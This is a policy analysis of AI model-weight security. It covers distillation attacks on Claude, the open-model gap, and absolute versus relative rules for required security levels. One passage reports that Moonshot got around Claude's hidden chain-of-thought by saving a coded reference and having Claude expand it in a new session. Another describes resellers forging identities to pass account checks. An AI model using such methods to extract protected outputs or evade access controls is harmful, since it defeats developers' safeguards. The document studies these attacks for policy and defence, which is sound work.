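Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation attacks. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In a June letter to two US senators, it said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The daily average in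 the September count is about two and a half times that in the June letter, either because the campaign grew or because Anthropic found more of it.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the June accusation. It had also not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who notes that developers everywhere use distillation and sees the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

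After American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry rejects the accusations as lacking evidence and adds that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also says the United States has ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. But a short interval is weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can collect a new model's answers as soon as it comes out.

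### How much distillation narrows the gap

Counting exchanges is much easier than telling how much they helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

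Independent writers tend towards the smaller estimates of distillation's effect. Lambert thinks distillation helps open models keep pace on popular benchmarks, but not necessarily by much. Brundage thinks the effect is sometimes overstated, and notes that even if DeepSeek's R1 did learn partly from OpenAI's o1, it remained weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, though like Lambert and Brundage it doesn't estimate the effect in months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the larger estimates, but it can run experiments on its own models that outsiders can't.

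Mythos Preview is a partial test of whether a developer needs to distil a leading model to match its abilities. About four months after Anthropic announced it, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed a similar ability to build complete attacks on software. Neither Mythos Preview nor its successor, Mythos 5, is available to the general public, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil either, so Z.ai apparently did this without Mythos Preview's answers.

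It may still have learned from other closed models. The US agencies allege that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. Blocking questions about hacking may therefore not be enough to stop a distilled model from getting better at it.

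### If capability escapes while the weights stay safe

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value if people with customer accounts distill the model into open ones. Suppose open models would take seven months after release to match the model in the earlier example without distillation, but four months with it. Preventing a theft on the first day would then deny the thief a seven-month advantage, down from ten.

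Distillation also makes the period before release more important, because outsiders normally can't query a model until its developer releases it. In the example, the share of the expected advantage that comes from thefts before release rises from half to two thirds. A company that expects others to distil its models soon after release therefore has more reason to concentrate its protection on unreleased models.

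Stealing the weights also gets an attacker more than collecting the model's answers does. Claude's long chains of reasoning are especially valuable for training, and Anthropic hides the raw text from customers, giving them a coded reference to it instead. Anthropic says Moonshot got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full text. Anthropic can close such gaps and ban the accounts, but it couldn't stop someone with a stolen copy of the model from recording all of its reasoning. Brundage expects that distillation will sometimes not be enough and that attackers will still want the weights.

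A distilled copy of a model can be misused much like a stolen one. Anthropic warns that the safeguards on its models don't transfer to models that others distil from them. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading therefore can't rely on weight security alone once the public can use the model.

Stopping distillation is also difficult. The US agencies recommend that companies watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. In April, the White House made its own accusation of "industrial-scale" campaigns and promised to act, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that export controls still didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

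Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, argues that half-measures are likely to fail because distillation is a by-product of a grey market that sells access to American models in China at 70–90% below the official prices. Its customers include students, professors and software developers. Intermediaries create accounts in bulk, forge identity documents, and sometimes recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. They also save their customers' conversations and sell them to model developers. Uren expects this market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban on using the models, like the export controls on Mythos and Fable that the government abandoned in June.

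Restricting access to a few trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, seems to work better, but it also keeps the model from most people who could benefit from it, including defenders.

### The downward spiral

Distillation raises the capability of the model that sets the baseline. Comparing security across developers, as Google's framework does, can instead lower the level of protection. If every developer is allowed to match the weakest protection of any comparable model, one careless developer lowers the standard for all.

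If developers match the average security level, security still falls, but more slowly. Suppose five developers guard comparable models at SL4 and a sixth at SL2. In each round, the five adjust their security to match the average of the others, while the sixth stays at SL2. The table treats the levels as a continuous scale.

| What each developer may match | Security of the five after one round | After ten rounds |
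|---|---|---|
| The weakest of the others | 2 | 2 |
| The average of the others | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| The median of the others | 4 | 4 |

If the rule uses the average, each reduction lowers the average further, and the five developers drift towards SL2 even though most started at SL4. Using the median prevents this as long as most developers have strong security. If most have weak security, the rule allows the rest to lower theirs to match.

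An open-weight release is the extreme case because its weights have no protection against theft, so if the comparison includes open models, the weakest protection among comparable models is zero.

A developer can't undo an open release, but a competitor with poor security can improve it, for example from SL2 to SL4. A rule could then require more of everyone again, though the improvement won't recover any weights stolen in the meantime.

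The release of an open model is permanent, but the model doesn't improve much by itself, so it doesn't justify weaker security for closed models that are much better. A competitor with poor security, by contrast, may guard each new model equally badly. Under a rule that lets developers match their rivals' security, that competitor would then lower the standard for the latest models every year. This is a reason to be stricter about excuses based on rivals' security than about those based on open models.

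### Whether open models could stop catching up

The baseline could stop rising if developers stopped publishing their best weights. It can't fall, because old open models remain available, but each new closed model would be further ahead of it. In the earlier example, a thief who stole the weights five months after release gained nothing. Here the thief would gain an advantage with no end date, so security would have to hold for years instead of months.

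One developer closing its models wouldn't stop the baseline from rising, because the baseline is the best open model from any developer. If the leading open developer withdrew and the next one was two months behind, the baseline would be delayed by only two months. It would stop rising only if every developer able to improve on it stopped publishing model weights.

Lambert estimated in April 2026 that the leading closed models had 3–5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), while the largest open ones had about 1 trillion. Larger models are harder to train and more expensive to run, and Lambert expected the best open models to fall behind in overall ability. But Lambert was much more optimistic about open models' narrow programming skills, which developers can train using public code. Open models could therefore fall behind in overall ability while staying close in hacking,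 one of the skills that matter most for weight security.

The releases have continued so far. Moonshot and Z.ai released much stronger open models in July and August, during the dispute over distillation, and by December the best open model was only about three months behind the leader in Raschka's tally. Chinese open models are also in demand in the United States. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to them. The ministry has an interest in emphasising this, but Hsiao also reports that American products have been built on Chinese models.

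Governments could restrict open release, but an American ban on publishing weights would barely lower the baseline, because the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, over whom the US government has little control. Lambert argues that a country that imposed such a ban would also quickly, and probably permanently, lose its influence over the technology, because another country would build the best open models and become the centre of the field.

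The United States could pressure Chinese companies through sanctions, but has hesitated to do so. According to Uren, the government dropped a plan in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Sanctions also might not stop a company from publishing its model's weights. They could even encourage it to, since a company that has trouble selling a service abroad can still win users there with a free download.

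China's government could stop most of the leading releases much more easily, but its public position in 2026 gave little sign that it would. In its reply to the American accusations, the commerce ministry praised open cooperation and defended American companies' use of Chinese open models, according to CSET's translation. Beijing also wants AI to be cheap and easy to use throughout Chinese manufacturing, and open weights help with that. The government might change its position if attackers used an open model to do serious damage inside China, or if a Chinese developer took a clear lead and the government wanted to keep that developer's model for itself.

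For now, a company planning its security should probably expect the baseline to keep rising but not rely on any particular date. If it assumes open models will catch up in four months but they take two years, its weights will be exposed for most of the time they are worth stealing.

### Whether better security encourages racing

There is also an argument that gaining more time could be harmful. Winning a race to build very powerful AI brings only a brief lead if a rival state can easily steal the winner's weights, so losing is not so bad. Better security makes the lead last longer, which makes winning more valuable and losing more dangerous and so gives both sides a stronger reason to race.

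A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two states compete, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If winning is worth *D* more than losing, each state does best by spending *D*/4. Let each month of lead be worth $40 billion. If a theft ends the lead after one month, *D* is $40 billion and each state spends $10 billion. If strong security extends the lead to seven months, *D* is $280 billion and each spends $70 billion.

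The model assumes that both states know how good the winner's security will be, but governments and companies keep such details secret, and each side may expect its own spies to succeed whatever the other does. Companies are also competing for customers now, which gives them a reason to race that doesn't depend much on foreign theft.

Poor security would be a bad way to slow a race. Criminals and other governments could steal the weights, not just the rival state, and the leader would have less reason to be careful. A developer that is six months ahead can spend some of that time on safety if its weights are secure. If it expects a rival to steal them next month, it can't count on having that time, and pausing may look pointless. Secure weights give the leader more opportunity to work on safety, though it's uncertain whether it would do so.

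Brundage uses a comparison with nuclear weapons to show that strong security is possible, but the comparison is also relevant to how rival states might behave. Countries with better controls on their nuclear weapons help others to secure theirs, because almost nobody benefits from unsecured warheads. Rival states might similarly agree that neither wants terrorists to have the weights of powerful models, and share methods of protecting them. But Brundage also credits nuclear security with making it cheaper to build a weapon than to steal one. That supports the racing argument, since a state that can't steal a model may build its own.

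Open models limit how far weight security can strengthen the incentive to race. In the example, they catch up seven months after the company finishes its model, so even perfect security can't extend the company's lead over them beyond that. If open release ended, this limit would disappear. Weight security would then do more to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and the argument that it encourages racing would also become stronger.

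## Combining relative and absolute triggers

A rule can combine an absolute trigger with a comparison to other models. The two will sometimes conflict, so it matters a great deal which one takes precedence.

### Four forms of rule

Let *A* be the security level a model needs because of its own abilities, and *R* the level it needs because of how it compares with other models. There are four simple ways to set the requirement.

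| Form | Required level | Existing texts that resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute only | *A* | Google's recommended levels, before any adjustment |
| Relative only | *R* | Kumar and Manning's frontier-connected threshold; "differential AI security" |
| Lower of the two | min(*A*, *R*) | The EU's exemption; the US Diffusion Rule; Google's adjustments; OpenAI's 2025 clause |
| Higher of the two | max(*A*, *R*) | Anthropic's extra duties when it leads or when its rivals are careful |

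Comparing a model with others can only reduce the security it needs under a lower-of-two rule, and can only increase it under a higher-of-two rule. The Diffusion Rule belongs in the lower-of-two row even though its threshold was the *larger* of two numbers. A larger threshold covers fewer models, so the comparison could only exempt models from security requirements.

Absolute triggers often include a comparison too, but with a fixed point in the past that new open models can't change. Google measures how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a team without the model would have to recruit a rare specialist, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

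A higher-of-two rule isn't necessarily stricter than a lower-of-two rule, because the starting level also matters. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite moved its policy from the lower-of-two form towards the higher-of-two form but, as Williams and Freund point out, it also lowered the starting level for future safeguards. (The policy isn't purely higher-of-two either, since Anthropic can also cite rivals' models as a reason to go ahead.)

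### The same models under each rule

Suppose every closed model needs at least SL2. The absolute trigger raises this requirement to SL4 if tests show that the model can give serious help with biological weapons or hacking. The relative trigger raises it to SL4 if the model is ahead of the best open-weight model on a general index.

| Closed model | Absolute only | Relative only | Lower of the two | Higher of the two |
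|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, far ahead of everything, with dangerous abilities | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| The same, but the tests miss the dangerous abilities | SL2 | SL4 | SL2 | SL4 |
| Equal to an open model, both below the danger threshold | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 | SL2 |
| Equal to an open model, both able to help make biological weapons | SL4 | SL2 | SL2 | SL4 |
| Specialised for hacking, with low general scores | SL4 | SL2 | SL2 | SL4 |
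| Old and dangerous, but since overtaken by open models | SL4 | SL2 | SL2 | SL4 |

Each form gives at least one result that its own supporters would probably reject.

People who favour absolute rules want security to match how dangerous a model is, but a rule without an end date would require SL4 for the old model indefinitely, even though anyone can download a better one. Protection loses value even without an open release. Sytsma (2026) argues in the RAND analysis *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated an ability at the frontier, it becomes cheaper to reproduce, so more people have a reason to acquire it and controls weaken without any change in policy. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a model that cost $300 million to train would cost about $11 million to reproduce three years later. That is close to the budget RAND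 assigns to an OC4 operation, so a state with enough chips might find it as easy to train the model as to steal it.

Under a relative rule, nobody pays to protect a model when a thief could get a comparable one for free. But some model is always ahead, so a closed model that led the index would need SL4 even if every AI model in the world were harmless. The rule would also require only SL2 for the hacking model, although a thief couldn't download anything like it.

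A lower-of-two rule avoids imposing SL4 on a harmless leader, but it also fails to require SL4 for the hacking model. Comparing models skill by skill would fix this, since the hacking model would then need SL4 under all four forms. It wouldn't help with the secret model whose dangerous abilities the tests miss. A lower-of-two rule leaves that model, the most capable in the world, at SL2 because a single test missed those abilities.

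Relaxing security when rivals are level is also risky because, although a thief then has little to gain from copying the weights, a saboteur may have more to gain than ever. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, argues that the United States and China would have more reason to sabotage each other's models if they were neck and neck as AI began to automate AI research. A project that lost weeks or months at that point might never catch up.

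Supporters of a higher-of-two rule want to be cautious, and many would accept guarding a leading model that tests as harmless, in case the tests are wrong. But if the aim is to stop misuse, SL4 is harder to defend for the old model or for the closed model in the biological weapons pair. The rule includes a comparison between models, but that comparison can't lower the required security level when the security no longer helps. The money might do more good protecting a newer model.

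Which of the two combined forms is better depends on how often the triggers are wrong. Suppose each trigger has a 20% chance of missing a model that needs SL4 and a 20% chance of selecting one that doesn't, and that their errors are independent.

| Form | Misses a model that needs SL4 | Requires SL4 needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Either trigger alone | 20% | 20% |
| Lower of the two | 36% | 4% |
| Higher of the two | 4% | 36% |

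In the earlier example, $200 million of security prevents $1 billion of expected harm. With those figures, the higher-of-two rule does better if more than a fifth of the models need SL4, and the lower-of-two rule does better if fewer do. Errors in practice are probably correlated, since a developer that puts little effort into testing will underestimate both a model's danger and its lead. That correlation would make the two rules more alike.

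### Margins change in months, but security takes years

All four forms assume that a developer can provide the required security when a trigger is met, but at the upper levels it usually can't.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the work might take years. But in August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed SL5 data centres that only run finished models, and concluded that proven technology is enough to build them today. They would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be much less suitable for researchers who need to keep changing a model.

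For development work, the SL5 Task Force's target is still some way off. In May 2025, Thiergart said the aim was to have SL5 available within three years. The task force's March 2026 draft gave 2028 or 2029, so after ten months of work the target date had not moved earlier. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that nobody can add at short notice, such as shielded buildings, staff vetting and chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Such chip features take years to develop, and a company has to influence the manufacturer during the chip's design.

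The draft requires each store of weights to stay in a single facility and caps the data that can leave it. Companies would have to move larger amounts on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. It is unclear whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

The clearest public cost estimate comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the US think tank IFP by Nevo, who was also first author on RAND's 2024 report. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars. The essay calls for a national effort over 2–3 years, and the estimate is for government-owned facilities run with private partners, so it doesn't show what one company would pay.

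Estimates for SL4 are vaguer. RAND describes the burden of SL4 mainly as lost productivity and convenience, and says it may require changes to how data centres are set up. Thiergart says SL4 doesn't need the coordination between industry and government that SL5 does, but guessed in 2025 that most leading developers were only finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

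Margins change much faster than this.

| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| Open models match a leading closed model's general ability | About 4 months (average for early 2026) |
| Open models match its hacking ability | About 6–7 months (October 2026) |
| A company switches on SL5 after preparing for it | 6 months (the task force's aim) |
| Companies and governments prepare SL5 | At least 2–3 years |

If preparation takes 30 months and open models need four months to match the leader, open models will match seven successive leading models before the security is ready. The gap can also change in that time. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI report that put open models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task, although Epoch used a different method then.

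A margin is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to start building security, though it can be a good basis for relaxing controls. Suppose a company spends $1 billion preparing strong security, which costs another $50 million in slower research for each month it is switched on. The security prevents $150 million of expected harm a month while the company has a model ahead of open ones, and none at other times. Over three years, the company is ahead for half the time, in six-month stretches.

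| When the security is on | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $2.8 billion | $2.7 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Only while ahead, with instant switching | $1.9 billion | $2.7 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Only after a lead appears, with a six-month delay | At least $1 billion | None | −$1 billion or worse |

A trigger based on a model's lead would be valuable if the company could change its security instantly. With a six-month delay, the added security takes effect just as each lead ends. The company would do better to have strong protection in place before a new model gets ahead, then relax it for that model once open models have clearly overtaken it.

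That works because an individual closed model's margin over open models mostly shrinks. Once open models have overtaken it, they will probably stay ahead unless its developer improves it. But a company can learn little from its current lead about whether it will have a model worth guarding in three years, so it has to forecast its own future abilities. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company approaching fully automated AI research, which is an absolute condition.

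Comparison can still help a company decide whether to build stronger security if the company is very far behind. A developer that trains with a hundredth of the leaders' compute and has trailed open models for years can reasonably expect to trail them for a few more, but a company near the frontier can't assume it will fall behind them.

Companies and governments can also prepare for wrong forecasts. Nevo proposes small pilot data centres that could house models in an emergency if they turn out, after training, to need exceptional protection. RAND's 2024 report generally recommends finishing one security level before investing in the next, but suggests that a company needing several levels within a few years start the slowest measures early. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that designing security into a new data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later,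 and is sometimes the only way to get it.

### What a comparison clause has to specify

A clause that relaxes security for overtaken models needs to be much more detailed than the EU's exemption.

A combined trigger should specify the exact versions of its reference models, taken from a list kept by a public testing body such as CAISI or the EU AI Office. If developers choose the reference models themselves, they can pick whichever open model and settings make their own model look weakest. The testing body can't rely on evidence from the open models' publishers either. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

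The list also needs a rule on whether a developer's own open models count toward its exemption. If they do, a company could publish one model to avoid having to guard several slightly weaker ones. Excluding them would remove this reason to publish, but it would sometimes require a developer to guard models no better than those a thief could already download.

The tests should cover each dangerous skill separately, after evaluators have retrained both models and given them tools as a capable attacker would. They also need an allowance for error. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 3 points, which is a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

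√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The open model would have to score about 7 points higher (1.645 × 4.2) for a regulator to be 95% confident that it is better. A model that really was 7 points better in each of five skills would pass any one of them half the time, but all five only 3% of the time. With four times as many tasks, the standard errors would halve and the required lead would fall to 3.5 points. The same model would then pass all five about 78% of the time. A regulator can therefore be strict without making the exemption useless, but only if the tests include enough tasks.

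How long a finding stays valid should depend on what was found. A finding that open models have overtaken a closed model could last until the developer changes that model or someone finds a much better way to use it. Google already checks models for material changes in ability after further training, and a similar check could end an exemption. A finding that a company trails its closed rivals is much less durable and should probably expire within a few months.

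A company that loses its exemption may quickly need strong security again, but nobody could build SL4 from scratch even in the six months the EU allows for replacing a lost reference model. A company should therefore keep its secure facilities running after it moves an old model out. It will probably need the space for newer models anyway.

The developer should have to prove that its model qualifies. This is a reasonable burden when the model is compared with open-weight models, because the developer can test those models as well as its own. It would be much harder to meet if the comparison included rivals' secret models.

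The clause should also limit which protections it relaxes. An equally capable open-weight model is a reason to spend less on preventing copying, but not on preventing sabotage or protecting private data in the weights. A fixed minimum, such as SL2, would keep ordinary precautions in place however the model compared with others.

Clauses that compare companies' security, as Google's and Anthropic's do, also need a common way to measure it. IAPS recommends that governments develop a security standard for AI data centres, which would let companies demonstrate their security credibly to customers, insurers and investors. The same evidence could show whether a rival protects its models at the level a company wants to match.

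### The case for simpler absolute rules

An absolute rule needs no list of reference models and no estimate of what rivals are hiding. Another company can't change a developer's duties overnight by publishing its weights. This makes it much easier to plan construction that takes years and gives chipmakers steadier demand for secure hardware.

An exemption can also discourage companies from building SL4 security. Suppose that preparing SL4 costs $1 billion, and a company without it would pay $1.5 billion in penalties. If the duty is certain, the company builds. If the company sees a 50% chance that open models will free it from the duty first, the expected penalty falls to $750 million, and it expects to save money by waiting. If it waits and is not exempted, its weights are exposed and it can't protect them quickly.

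Absolute rules can also encourage this kind of calculation. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. They also write that Anthropic's exception for when rivals were careless would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk. Independent testing would help with both problems, and it is simpler when the tester has to judge only one model.

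The main drawback of an absolute rule is that it can require unnecessary security, which matters more for some companies than others. A leading developer would save little by relaxing security for an old model that open models have overtaken, because it still needs strong security for its next one. A company that never leads could save much more, because it would otherwise have to build SL4 for models worse than those anyone can download.

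A regulator could help such companies without comparing every model. It could review the absolute threshold once a year and raise it for abilities that open models already provide. If open models are equally likely to overtake a closed one at any time of year, its developer would wait six months on average for the next review. That delay seems small compared with the benefit of a rule that companies can understand years ahead, provided the regulator raises the threshold separately for each ability and no higher than the level open models have reached.

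An absolute duty could also start with a minimum level of staffing or investment instead of SL4. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to such a minimum for its safety goals, regardless of its competitors. A similar commitment for security would let a company make progress on the slow work before anyone knew which model would need it.

The argument for absolute rules is stronger for laws than for company policies. Nevo warns that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its competitors don't. Anthropic won't promise SL4 unilaterally for the same reason. A law can impose the same cost on every competitor it covers, though not on developers abroad.
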